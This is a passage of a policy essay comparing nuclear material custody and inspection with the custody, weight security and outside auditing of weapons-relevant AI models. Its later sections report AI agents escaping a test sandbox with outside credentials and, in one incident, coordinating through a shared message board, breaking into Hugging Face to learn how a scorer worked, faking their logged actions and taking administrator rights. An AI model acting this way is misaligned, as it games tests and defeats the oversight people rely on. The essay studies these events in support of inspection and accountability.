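The inspector general's office conducted the inquiry quickly and did not verify everything it was told. Guards said maintenance workers often turned up at night without warning. The agency that runs the weapons sites questioned this, and the inspector general could not reconcile the two accounts. Officials also disagreed about whether the agency had left out an extra barrier around the building because the building was strong enough without it or because of money. None of this affects the main finding, since the intruders plainly reached the wall.

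Y-12 repaired the camera, began adding barriers and put the guards under the same contractor as the equipment. But the DOE Office of Inspector General later reported that an inspector at the site had found a copy of the next day's guard test in a patrol vehicle. According to *Y-12 Drops the Ball on Security Upgrades*, a commentary from the American watchdog group POGO, the inspector general found in 2015 that Y-12 had spent over $50 million on its security systems and still had no complete way to manage them together.

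### The engineer from Podolsk

In 1992 Leonid Smirnov, a long-serving chemical engineer at the Luch nuclear plant in Podolsk, near Moscow, stole about 1.5 kilograms of uranium enriched to 90 per cent. Inflation had cut the value of his salary sharply, and he hoped to sell the uranium and buy household appliances. He took it home in small amounts over several months and kept it on his balcony. The plant's staff did not notice, because its accounts allowed for some loss in processing and the thefts were within that allowance.

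Police caught him by accident that October. He was at the railway station, on his way to look for a buyer in Moscow, when they arrested some neighbours he was with for stealing from their own workplace. A court gave him three years' probation.

Smirnov had no known accomplice, no buyer and no criminal organization behind him. Background checks would probably not have stopped someone who had worked at the plant for decades and stole because his circumstances had changed. A strict two-person rule would have made the theft much harder. As a nuclear-weapon state, Russia did not have to put the plant under IAEA safeguards. Ordinary safeguards might not have caught him anyway, because he took only about 1.35 kilograms of uranium-235, roughly a twentieth of a significant quantity. That amount would count as Category II under the convention.

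His case is unusually well documented because he confessed and later gave interviews. It shows that an insider could steal weapon-usable uranium in the disorder after the Soviet collapse, but not how often others did so without being caught.

### Counting lost and stolen material

The IAEA's Incident and Trafficking Database collects reports from 145 states of nuclear and other radioactive material that has escaped official control. It recorded 4,626 incidents from 1993 to 2025, a period that begins just after Smirnov's theft. Figures in Physics Today's *IAEA tracks unauthorized incidents involving radioactive material* (2026) and Nuclear News' *More than half of material thefts reported to IAEA occurred during transport* (2026) break down as follows:

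| IAEA's assessment | Incidents, 1993–2025 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Likely trafficking or malicious use | 359 | 8% |
| Intent unknown | 1,120 | 24% |
| Probably neither | 3,147 | 68% |

Only about 14 per cent of the incidents involved nuclear material such as uranium or plutonium. Most of the rest involved items such as contaminated goods and medical or industrial radiation sources. Thieves may take the radiation sources for their scrap metal. Of the 730 thefts or attempted thefts, almost 55 per cent happened during authorized transport, and the share has been close to 70 per cent in the past decade. This is a reason to move dangerous material as little as possible, although the thieves may often have wanted the vehicle more than its load.

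Most seizures of weapons-usable nuclear material have involved a few grams. Some involved kilograms, most recently in 1994. Most traffickers have been opportunists with little technical skill, though a few recent cases looked better organized.

The yearly totals are hard to interpret. States reported 147 incidents in 2024, and the IAEA (2025) linked only three of them to likely trafficking or malicious use. They reported 236 in 2025, but the agency attributes the rise to late reports of older incidents. Reporting is voluntary, and those 236 came from 34 of the 145 states. The other 111 may have had no incidents, failed to detect them, or chosen not to report them. Better border detectors can also raise the count while theft is falling.

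The database's largest gap is successful crime, because a sale of plutonium that nobody noticed would leave no entry. The IAEA acknowledges that it does not know how many sales have succeeded. The absence of large seizures since 1994 is encouraging and fits with better protection in the former Soviet Union, but it doesn't prove that nobody has stolen a large amount.

### Secrecy and openness

People who guard nuclear material want to keep secret its location, the strength of the guard force and any broken cameras. The convention does not require governments to supply information that would endanger the protection of nuclear material, and the amendment calls on them to keep such information confidential.

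Protecting material against theft relies on secrecy, but safeguards require a government to tell inspectors where its material is and how much there is. The two are usually compatible because the IAEA keeps most of this information confidential. Access is harder to reconcile, because guards want to know about visitors in advance and keep them away from sensitive areas, while an inspector may want to see another building at short notice. The Additional Protocol lets a host country hide its security arrangements and commercial secrets from inspectors.

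In February 2026 Iran told the IAEA in a letter that normal safeguards conflicted with its essential security considerations. The danger of air strikes was real, but a government hiding a weapons programme could have said the same thing. Inspectors could not tell from the letter whether Iran was protecting its uranium or concealing what it had done with it.

Secrecy can also protect bad guards from criticism. Countries have an interest in how well their neighbours protect plutonium, since a thief could take it across a border, but they have no right to check. The IAEA issues press releases about its advisory missions but keeps details confidential, so outsiders may learn that experts visited but not how serious the problems were.

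The Y-12 inquiry was a workable compromise between openness and secrecy. The inspector general published who had failed and why, but gave only management the details that might help an attacker. Congress and the public could then press for repairs. Few governments publish such candid reports about their nuclear sites, which makes American security look worse by comparison than it may be.

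## Holding a weapons-relevant AI model at a few sites

Two American companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, already keep some AI models under a private form of custody. No treaty requires it, and the companies write most of the rules themselves. Both keep the models' weights closed and decide which customers may ask about which subjects.

### One model with two sets of locks

On 1 September 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards. Anyone can use Fable. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, automatic filters check requests to Fable and redirect some of them to other Anthropic models. The redirected requests are research questions in the life sciences and some cybersecurity work, such as writing code to exploit a flaw. Mythos has looser filters in these two fields, but Anthropic offers it only to vetted users, who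 at first were all American organizations. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the same division for the versions released that November.

According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the September pair, the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that it could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* notes that in an exercise with the November version, 13 of the 16 participants who worked on a problem about viruses that infect bacteria said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. These were self-assessments, though, and graders had never scored a plan from these exercises above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

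Anthropic has adjusted the filters often because they also block harmless questions. In August it cut Fable's biology blocks by about 85 per cent but still barred work such as virology and toxicology, according to *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026). Biology blocks fell by about another 40 per cent between the September and November versions, according to *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026). Anthropic says the protection is as robust as before. By contrast, the WHO's published 20 per cent limit on smallpox DNA has not changed since 1994.

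OpenAI's restrictions mostly concern hacking. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) rates the GPT-6 Astra model as "Critical" in cybersecurity, meaning that it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released Astra broadly two days later but reserved its strongest cyber functions for a small group of testers (OpenAI, *Safety overview*, 2026). In November it added GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra with further training in security work, for selected customers only (Help Net Security, *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed*, 2026).

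| Model | Who may use it | Main restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anyone | Other models answer most biology research questions and high-risk cyber requests |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | Vetted organizations | Looser filters in biology and cybersecurity |
| GPT-6 Astra | The public | Advanced cyber functions only for approved users |
| GPT-6 Cyber | Selected security customers | OpenAI monitors for work outside the authorized scope |

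Governments can restrict access to AI models, a kind of power the WHO has never had over a smallpox repository. In June 2026, the United States imposed export controls on the first Fable and Mythos models after researchers found a way around their filters. Anthropic then suspended access for everyone until the government lifted the controls at the end of the month, according to the Austrian news.at report *Anthropic gibt Claude Fable 5.2 für alle frei*.

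Weapons-relevant AI models are general-purpose systems that can also act as agents, running programs and carrying out long tasks. A custodian therefore has to prevent the model from escaping as well as from being stolen. Anthropic tested for escapes in a deliberately weakened enclosure, mostly with tasks that the model could complete only by escaping. Mythos 5.1 used files or credentials from outside the enclosure in 21 per cent of the scenarios, and Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1 per cent.

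### Scientific models without goals

No non-agentic scientific model is publicly known to be held under comparable rules. The Scientist AI that Bengio and colleagues proposed is still in development. The closest existing systems are specialized biology models, which make predictions about molecules or DNA and take no actions.

Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 3, which predicts the shapes of proteins and other molecules, is one of the more restricted models. Since November 2024, DeepMind has given the model's weights to academic researchers on request, for non-commercial use. This kind of licence controls who holds a copy, but it mainly separates academic from commercial users and does little to distinguish safe questions from dangerous ones.

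The Arc Institute, an American research organization, instead let anyone download the weights of Evo 2, a model that learns patterns in DNA. It trained the model without the genomes of viruses that infect humans, other animals or plants, so that every copy would be poor at work involving those viruses.

Even a tool with no goals can make an agent more capable. In work with a medical aim, Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 open-source protein-design programs, and nearly half of its designs across 12 targets worked in external laboratory tests, compared with the 10 to 15 per cent that Anthropic calls typical. A custodian who guards only the general model, or only the specialized tools, may misjudge what someone could do with both.

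### How hard the weights are to steal

The usual scale for the security of weights comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues at RAND, an American research organization. They identified 38 ways to steal weights, estimated which kinds of attacker could manage each, and defined five security levels by the strongest attacker a developer could probably stop.

| Security level | Attackers the developer could probably stop |
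|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Ordinary operations by leading state cyber agencies |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states |

The levels work much like a nuclear plant's design basis threat, except that no national authority tells a developer which one to meet. In 2025, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found commitments on weight security in 11 developers' policies. Those commitments vary in strength. According to *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, a commentary written before the 2026 models, Google DeepMind said it had reached SL2, while OpenAI said it had sufficiently reduced the risk but did not say which attackers it could stop. Anthropic had excluded some insiders from the attackers its standard covers shortly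 before it had to meet that standard, and the commentary points out that many outside attackers can get in by hacking an insider.

The public claims for 2026 are hardly more precise. When OpenAI first suspected that Astra might reach the Critical level, it promised "enhanced model weight protections and encryption" and isolated testing, but its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) names no RAND level. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, another commentary, puts the leading developers at roughly SL3, an outsider's estimate that no published audit confirms. If this is right, the developers could stop a criminal gang but probably not a determined intelligence service.

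Work on SL5 is at an early stage. A first version of an *SL5 Standard for AI Security* appeared in 2026, written for data centres whose owners also need to keep developing and updating their models. Security conflicts with development because engineers work faster when they can easily access the weights. A speaker in the FAR.AI research group's talk *Security* said that developers sometimes still kept weights on researchers' own machines and laptops, but expected the weights to move into data centres.

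### What a few sites would gain

Nevo and colleagues recommended keeping all copies of a model's weights on a limited number of closely monitored systems and reducing the number of people with access. This is the same approach as the WHO's smallpox policy. A government could go further and require a developer to keep a guarded model at two or three named data centres.

The gain in security could be large. Suppose that each site has a 2 per cent chance of losing the weights in a year, and that the risks are independent. With two sites, the chance of at least one theft is

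1 − 0.98² ≈ 4 per cent

With thirty sites it is

1 − 0.98³⁰ ≈ 45 per cent

A thief needs to succeed at only one site, because each site holds a complete copy of the model. In practice, the risks at different sites are not independent. If all thirty sites run the same software, one flaw may expose them all, and closing 28 of them would help less than the calculation suggests. Closing them would still leave fewer employees to check, fewer machines to inspect, and more money to spend on each remaining site.

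Keeping the model at two sites under one named custodian would also make responsibility clearer, so a regulator would at least know whom to ask about a security fault. Split responsibility was part of what went wrong at Y-12, and the same confusion could easily arise with a model that runs in several companies' data centres.

### Copies and crowds

Stealing a copy of a model's weights leaves the original in place, so an inventory check would not reveal the theft. The custodian therefore has to monitor data leaving the systems that hold the weights, much as the IAEA uses cameras and seals at plants where nuclear material accounts are too imprecise. The weights of a large model fill a very large file, which makes their removal easier to notice. Anthropic said in 2025 that it had begun to limit how fast data could leave the systems holding its weights.

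Such a limit works less well at a busier site. Suppose the weights take up one terabyte and each answer about 6 kilobytes. A site that sends out a million answers a day releases 6 gigabytes, so a stolen copy of the weights would equal about 167 days of normal traffic. A site with 100 million answers a day would send that much in less than two days. Large reprocessing plants have the same problem with plutonium, because the amount stolen could be small compared with the amount they normally process.

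It is hard to serve the public while keeping a model's weights at only a few sites. The two smallpox repositories have hardly any customers. Fable 5.1, by contrast, went on sale directly from Anthropic and through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so its weights are probably stored in many data centres. Fable and Mythos are the same model, so a thief who took Fable's weights would also have Mythos. Restricting Mythos to vetted users limits who can query it but does not make the weights harder to steal.

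A developer could avoid this by training a separate model for the public and keeping the stronger one at a few sites. GPT-6 Cyber is a small step in that direction, because OpenAI trained it separately from Astra, its public model. But OpenAI also rates Astra as Critical, so guarding only GPT-6 Cyber would leave a very capable model on general sale. To follow the smallpox example strictly, OpenAI would have to withdraw Astra from ordinary customers, at great commercial cost.

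The number of accounts with access to a model can also grow. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* mentions that the company extended Project Glasswing, its programme for giving security teams early access to Mythos models, to about 150 new organizations in more than fifteen countries. In April 2026, on the day Anthropic announced the programme, an unauthorized group reportedly reached an early Mythos model through a contractor's access. The reports do not mention anyone copying the weights, and storing every copy in one vault would not have kept the group out.

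### A head start of a few months

Protecting one model perfectly would not stop another developer from training an equally capable one. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that open models, whose weights anyone can download, trail the best closed ones by about four months. In July, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, put the gap at four to seven months on cyber tasks and warned against applying that figure to other fields.

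If the general estimate held for Mythos 5.1, an open model of similar ability would appear around January 2027. For hacking alone, the range would extend to about April. Neither figure is a forecast for biology. An open model might match Mythos at writing software and still know much less about pathogens, particularly if its developer had left that material out. It might also know more than its general scores would indicate, if its developer had trained it heavily on biology.

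A few months help defenders more in some fields than in others. In cybersecurity, defenders can use the time to fix the flaws an attacker would exploit. OpenAI's researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser, and Firefox's maker, Mozilla, has already fixed many of them. A later open model cannot exploit those fixed flaws, at least on computers whose owners install the update. Defenders cannot remove biological vulnerabilities this way, and countermeasures usually take longer to develop. After scientists published the genome of the COVID-19 virus in January 2020, it took an exceptional effort to get the first fully tested vaccines authorized by that December. Four months of secrecy about a biological model would end long before most countermeasures were ready.

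The gap also depends partly on what custodians do. In distillation, another developer trains its model on the answers of a more advanced one. Anthropic says this often happens on an industrial scale, through thousands of fake accounts. Fewer accounts and stricter identity checks would leave copiers fewer answers to train on. If only vetted scientists can get Mythos's best answers on biology, open models may take longer to catch up in biology than in fields where anyone can ask. That is a good reason to control access to the model's answers as well as its weights, though nobody has yet measured how much time this gains.

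Know-how leaks even more easily. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) covers the methods developers use to build better models, which are spread across code, documents, messages and people's memories. A brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen may be enough to pass some of them on, and RAND counts 44 ways they could leak. An engineer who moves to a rival legally takes years of this knowledge along, even if the weights are locked in a vault.

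Some security researchers argue that restricting access mostly hurts defenders. According to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*, they complain that the limits in OpenAI's programme for defenders put them at a disadvantage to attackers who use open models with the safeguards removed. This complaint carries more weight as open models catch up with the guarded one. Letting a few defenders use the guarded model first gives them an advantage while it is clearly better than anything an attacker can download, but once an open model matches it, the restriction hinders only the defenders.

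### Guarding the chips

If custody of a finished model delays others by only a few months, governments might do better to guard what a developer needs to make one. Nuclear safeguards similarly concentrate on uranium enrichment and plutonium separation because fissile material is harder to obtain than a bomb design. For AI, the two obvious things to guard are large clusters of computer chips and sensitive biological data.

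| | Enriched uranium | AI chips | Sensitive biological data | Ordered DNA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can the holder copy it? | No | No | Yes, at almost no cost | Yes, in a laboratory |
| Is it part of the dangerous product? | Yes | No | Partly, as patterns in the weights | Yes |
| Where could someone check it? | Enrichment plants and stores | Chip factories, sales and large data centres | Databases and the laboratories that produce it | The companies that make it |

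Like enriched uranium, advanced AI chips are hard to make and hard to hide in bulk. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of them, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML supplies. Training a leading model takes tens of thousands of these chips, in buildings that draw as much power as a town. A terrorist group could not build such a cluster, just as it could not build an enrichment plant. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, so governments already treat them as a bottleneck.

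The comparison between uranium and computing clusters fails once the model is trained. Each new bomb needs more uranium, but a developer can copy a trained model without using the cluster again. Running a copy for a few people takes far fewer chips than training did, perhaps a single rack of servers. Controls on clusters would do little to stop someone from running stolen weights or a downloaded open model. They have to take effect before the developer finishes training, or at the latest before it publishes the model.

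The amount of computing that matters also keeps shrinking. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) found that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. If a dangerous ability took 16,000 chips to train today, at that rate it would take 2,000 in two years, after three halvings, even if chips got no faster. The IAEA has kept the same significant quantities since the 1970s, and its critics are asking for a single change. A threshold for chips would need revising every year or so, and each revision would extend it to many more data centres that do harmless work.

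Inspectors cannot tell from a chip what it has been used for, the way they can from the dust in an enrichment plant. A cluster that trained a dangerous model looks the same afterwards as one that trained a translation program, and inspectors could distinguish them only by examining their records. That raises the same difficulties as inspecting the developers themselves.

Guarding chips is still worth doing if governments accept its limits. It could keep the number of leading developers small enough for a regulator to know them all, and it would give the regulator a physical item to count. It offers much less protection against the abilities that leading models had a year earlier, which a small hostile group would probably start with.

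### Guarding the data

A rule on pathogen data would not affect most developers, unlike a rule on chips, which affects everyone who trains a large model. The case for restricting data depends on whether excluding the dangerous material from training keeps a model from gaining that knowledge.

The evidence is mixed on whether filtering training data keeps dangerous knowledge out of a model. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) removed text related to biological threats from the training data of a language model of moderate size. The model did badly on questions about the subject but kept its general abilities, and it regained little of the missing knowledge even after considerable further training on such text. It could still use the missing information, however, if someone supplied it along with the question. Black and colleagues (2025) took Evo 2, the DNA model whose makers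 had left many viruses out of its training data, and trained it further on the genomes of viruses that infect people. It recovered some ability to predict related sequences but performed weakly on a more practical test.

In both cases, leaving data out protects only as long as users cannot get it elsewhere. They already can for well-known pathogens such as variola, whose genome is public. Leaving the genome out makes misuse a little more work, which may stop a casual user but not a trained virologist.

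DNA orders are a closer parallel than uranium, because a database could screen requests for its most sensitive files much as DNA companies screen their orders. The DNA company has more control, since it supplies a physical object and can refuse to make another, while a database can't control a file after releasing it. The WHO's old rule against passing on variola DNA relied on a register of physical samples, and an equivalent rule for files would depend almost entirely on trust.

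Data custody therefore makes most sense for unpublished results. Measurements of how particular changes to a virus affect its spread would be more useful to a dangerous model than another copy of a known genome, and only a few laboratories can produce them. A government that funds such work could require the laboratory to keep the results in a secure facility, where approved scientists could train or run models on them without taking the data away. Work with live smallpox virus is similarly restricted to Atlanta and Koltsovo. Restricting the data would slow research on vaccines and on detecting dangerous new variants, which uses the same measurements, so the facility's operators would have to decide quickly on outside requests.

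## Inspecting the custodian of an AI model

A rule that keeps an AI model at two sites does little good if only the developer can check its own compliance. IAEA inspectors visit nuclear plants and WHO teams visit the smallpox repositories, but no global body has the right to inspect an AI developer.

### From OpenAI's statement to the United Nations

*Governance of superintelligence*, a 2023 statement by OpenAI, said the world would probably need "something like an IAEA" for efforts to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. This international authority would inspect systems, require audits and test compliance with safety standards for any project above a set threshold of capability or of resources such as computing power. The proposal was meant for systems far beyond those of 2023, so a model could fall below the threshold and still give real help with a weapon.

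Some governments and the UN secretary-general have since taken up the idea, but their proposals have not yet given inspectors access to laboratories. In September 2026 Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, proposed an international institution that could set standards, help with verification and bring states together when AI passes certain levels of capability. Støre compared it to the IAEA, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”* reports that 22 states signed the declaration, but not the United States, China, Britain or France. Stubb would prefer an IAEA-like body within the UN but left other forms open so that nobody would reject the plan merely for its link to the UN. The Brussels Times'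 *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026) reports that in November the secretary-general, António Guterres, asked member states to agree within the next year on a framework with independent oversight.

British and American government agencies already test leading models under voluntary agreements with the developers. The main argument for inspection is that other countries should have the same assurance. Accascina (2026), in *UN Approaching AI From Wrong Side*, asks why the other 191 countries should go without it, and points out that the IAEA inspects nuclear facilities on behalf of countries that could never build such a system themselves.

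IAEA inspection is a limited precedent for inspecting AI developers. The leading developers are in the United States and China, both recognized nuclear-weapon states, where the IAEA inspects only a few facilities that the governments have volunteered. An AI agency with the same rules would know the most about countries that have no leading developer.

Vadim Kozyulin, a researcher at the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy, told the Russian news site Lenta that an IAEA for AI was unlikely because the spread of the technology is so hard to control. His objection applies more strongly to copies of finished models than to the large data centres that train them.

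Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, made the most careful case for optimism. He reviewed the checks on non-proliferation, on American and Soviet missiles and on nuclear tests, and found no known major failure by the strongest system of each kind. Earlier, weaker systems had missed serious violations, as in Iraq. The record includes only violations that were eventually discovered, but it shows that verification improved after it failed. Baker concluded that the problems of verifying an AI treaty could become no worse than those already overcome in nuclear arms control. For that to happen, engineers would need secure and affordable ways to check chips without exposing what runs on them, and governments would need to set up a limited inspection system early, so that they could expand it when they had the political will.

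Baker considered only training on thousands of specialized chips, so his conclusion does not extend to a finished model answering questions. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) also notes that nuclear inspectors take physical measurements that any trained expert can compare with an agreed standard, while nobody has an equivalent measurement that would reveal a harmful AI outcome in advance. Research into the inner workings of models has not yet produced evidence that all experts would accept.

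### What an inspector could look at

Suppose a developer has promised to keep a guarded model at two sites, let only approved people use it and maintain certain filters. An inspector could ask for five kinds of evidence.

| Question | Evidence | How the custodian could falsify it | What it might expose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can reach the weights? | Staff lists, access logs | Leave out an account or edit the log | Security arrangements |
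| Where do copies run? | Checks of servers and network traffic | Run a copy on undeclared servers | Sites and computing capacity |
| What do people ask? | Records of questions and answers | Send some questions around the log | Users' research |
| Are the safeguards on? | The inspector's own test questions | Tighten the filters for the visit | Weak points in the filters |
| What is the developer training? | Chip use, code, training records | Mislabel a run or split it up | Data, methods and model design |

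The closest equivalent to an IAEA seal for model weights is a hash, a short string of characters that a program calculates from a file. Any change to the file almost certainly changes the hash. An inspector could record the hash of the approved weights and later confirm that each server still holds the same file. An intact seal on a can of plutonium also shows that the plutonium is not somewhere else, but a matching hash does not rule out copies of the weights elsewhere. A thief could also alter one number in a stolen copy, and a search for the original hash would then miss it.

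The inspector would therefore also want to monitor what leaves the data centre. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes checking all traffic between a data centre and the outside world. The method covers a whole cluster at once, so inspectors need not examine each chip. It would miss a disk that an employee carried out, and it works only for clusters the inspector knows about.

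Someone also has to visit the building to confirm that the declared link is the only one. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection of data centres as possible now, but labour-intensive and unable to provide continuous monitoring. AVERI, an institute launched in January 2026 by Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, has defined four levels of assurance for AI audits. The highest includes short-notice visits, destructive tests on sample chips and constant monitoring for deception, but Brundage and his co-authors do not yet consider it technically or organizationally feasible.

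Query logs are the best evidence that a custodian has asked its own model forbidden questions. They are also the most sensitive records, since a drug company's questions may reveal what it is about to patent. A program could search the log on the custodian's own computers and show the inspector only the suspicious entries, a compromise modeled on managed access, the Additional Protocol's rules for keeping secrets from inspectors. To check that the log is complete, the inspector could compare it with approved users' own records, much as the IAEA matches exports with imports, or with the amount of data that left the building. Either comparison would catch missing entries only if the custodian did not control both sets of records.

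Inspectors can test the safeguards by asking the model forbidden questions. They should do some of this through ordinary accounts that the custodian cannot recognize, because it might tighten the filters if it knew it was being tested. Test questions about biology may be dangerous to share, but there are ways to hide them from the developer. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a confidential biosecurity test in which the secure computation took just over a minute. It also quotes Google DeepMind researchers as writing that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts" about an arrangement it describes separately. Even when the questions are hidden, customers might get a different model from the one tested, so the inspector would still have to check that the hashes match.

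Outsiders have already found faults this way. In October 2026 METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents and had found several new vulnerabilities. A METR employee had done the same at Anthropic in the spring, with a similar result. These exercises tested monitoring for misbehaving AI. An inspector of a guarded model would want similar tests of the filters that stop people from getting weapons-relevant knowledge from it.

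Inspecting a large training run would reveal the most about a developer's methods. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 possible ways to verify limits on AI research, including search warrants, whistleblowers and reviews of training code. Scher warns that some are not ready to use and that others may prove undesirable. Code review is more convincing alongside records of which chips ran and for how long, because a developer who hides part of the code must also explain the computing time it used.

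### The rights that exist now

The European Commission has the strongest legal powers over general-purpose AI models. Since August 2026 it has been able to enforce the EU's AI Act against their developers. It can demand documents, appoint independent experts and evaluate a model itself, with access to the source code if necessary. It can order a developer to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market, and can fine the company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. The article on evaluations allows access to the model but does not mention entering a data centre. The Act also exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, the uses to which a government would be most likely to divert a guarded model.

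An Illinois law, SB 315, provides for audits of AI developers from 2028. The voluntary White House accord of September 2026 encourages companies to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to a CNBC report carried in Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). The accord, signed by Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, does not specify who pays the auditors or how much they may see.

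Anthropic has gone furthest in opening itself to outside inspection. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised in September to embed outside evaluators, and by mid-October six METR employees had desks at the company, company laptops and internal tools similar to those its own risk assessors use. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* lists what they may not see, including customer data, lawyers' advice and the design of the models. Anthropic withholds the design because the evaluators may also work for its competitors. The exclusion of customer data matters more for custody, because the evaluators cannot freely read the records that would best reveal misuse by a vetted user.

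METR may publish its findings without Anthropic's permission. Anthropic can require it to remove information in a few predefined categories, but METR can then say publicly whether it thinks the removals were justified. Other evaluators have weaker rights. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, carries out narrower reviews and needs Anthropic's consent to publish. SecureBio is on the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers, even though it has the most relevant expertise for evaluating a model with weapons knowledge.

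Anthropic also chose Accenture, a consulting company, as an embedded evaluator and pays it directly. The two companies already run a joint business. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that a group of evaluators wrote an open letter objecting to giving this role to anyone who has other significant business with a laboratory. The IAEA avoids this conflict because its member states fund it.

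OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match Anthropic, and on 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four organizations. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the terms fall well short of Altman's promise. Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI, will have six people at OpenAI for four months. It cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Transluce, another testing group, has six weeks and may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. METR will examine misbehaviour in one large training run. Goodfire will study the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

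None of the four assessments will check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments, which a custody inspector would ask about first. OpenAI describes these as first assessments and intends broader ones, so the terms may improve. Still, a plant operator under IAEA safeguards cannot choose which parts of its accounts the inspectors examine.

### METR's six days at OpenAI

The most detailed outside examination so far followed an attack by OpenAI's agents. In July 2026 OpenAI was running a hacking test in which tens of thousands of AI agents worked separately. Many had tasks they could not complete by the permitted method. Some discovered they could leave one another messages in a shared software store, and about 1,200 used it. Roughly 700 of them broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, apparently to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked.

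OpenAI invited two METR employees and one from Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes six days on OpenAI's premises over three visits. The investigators received more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning. They also questioned nine OpenAI researchers.

On the first two visits, METR had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of intrusion. After METR pointed out the gap, OpenAI supplied a much larger set covering the agents that had used the message board, and METR significantly expanded and revised its report in response. If OpenAI had refused, METR could have complained but had no right to the additional transcripts.

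METR also found a way to check whether the records were complete. It drew 100 messages at random from the board and looked in the transcripts for the action that wrote each one. It concluded that its transcripts covered the agents responsible for well over 95 per cent of the activity. Even a small sample can support a claim like this. If 5 per cent of messages had no matching agent, the chance that 100 random messages would all have one is

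0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.6 per cent

The weakness is that both sets of records came from OpenAI.

The agents had interfered with the evidence. At least 7 per cent of the transcripts contained faked actions, in which an agent appeared to run one command but ran another. All the fakes that METR found were small experiments and easy to spot. But by 19 July agents had gained administrator rights over the system that held the message board, and OpenAI copied the board's contents a day later. METR thought it unlikely that agents had altered the messages, but could not rule it out. A non-agentic model, like plutonium, would not alter the records that inspectors rely on, so its custodian would be easier to inspect.

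To read every transcript in six days, three people would each have had to read about 72 a day, and many ran to millions of words or word fragments. METR therefore left much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 of computing credit from OpenAI. Sol was also one of the two models in the attack and accounted for about 5 per cent of the agents. It made mistakes, sometimes described malicious acts too charitably, and might have misled the investigators without their noticing.

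The terms of the agreement left other questions unanswered. METR could not query the main model involved, which OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted, or search OpenAI's systems directly. OpenAI had wiped an earlier message board on 6 July, so METR had to accept OpenAI's assurance that nothing critical had happened between 26 June and 6 July. The agreement also excluded from METR's review how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern and whether OpenAI's remedies would work. The report is therefore good evidence of what the agents did but provides little evidence of whether their custodian was negligent.

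OpenAI could remove any non-public information before publication. METR states that the removals left out nothing important to its conclusions, except where noted in the report. It also admits that it made some drafting and redaction decisions partly to avoid discouraging companies from inviting investigators. A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, on the forum LessWrong, argued that investigators should have the same access and editorial independence as the US agency that investigates transport accidents, by law if necessary. With legal powers, investigators would not need the company's willingness, but the work would still take as long. METR has said that a full investigation of such an incident, including its causes, could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

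### After a bad finding

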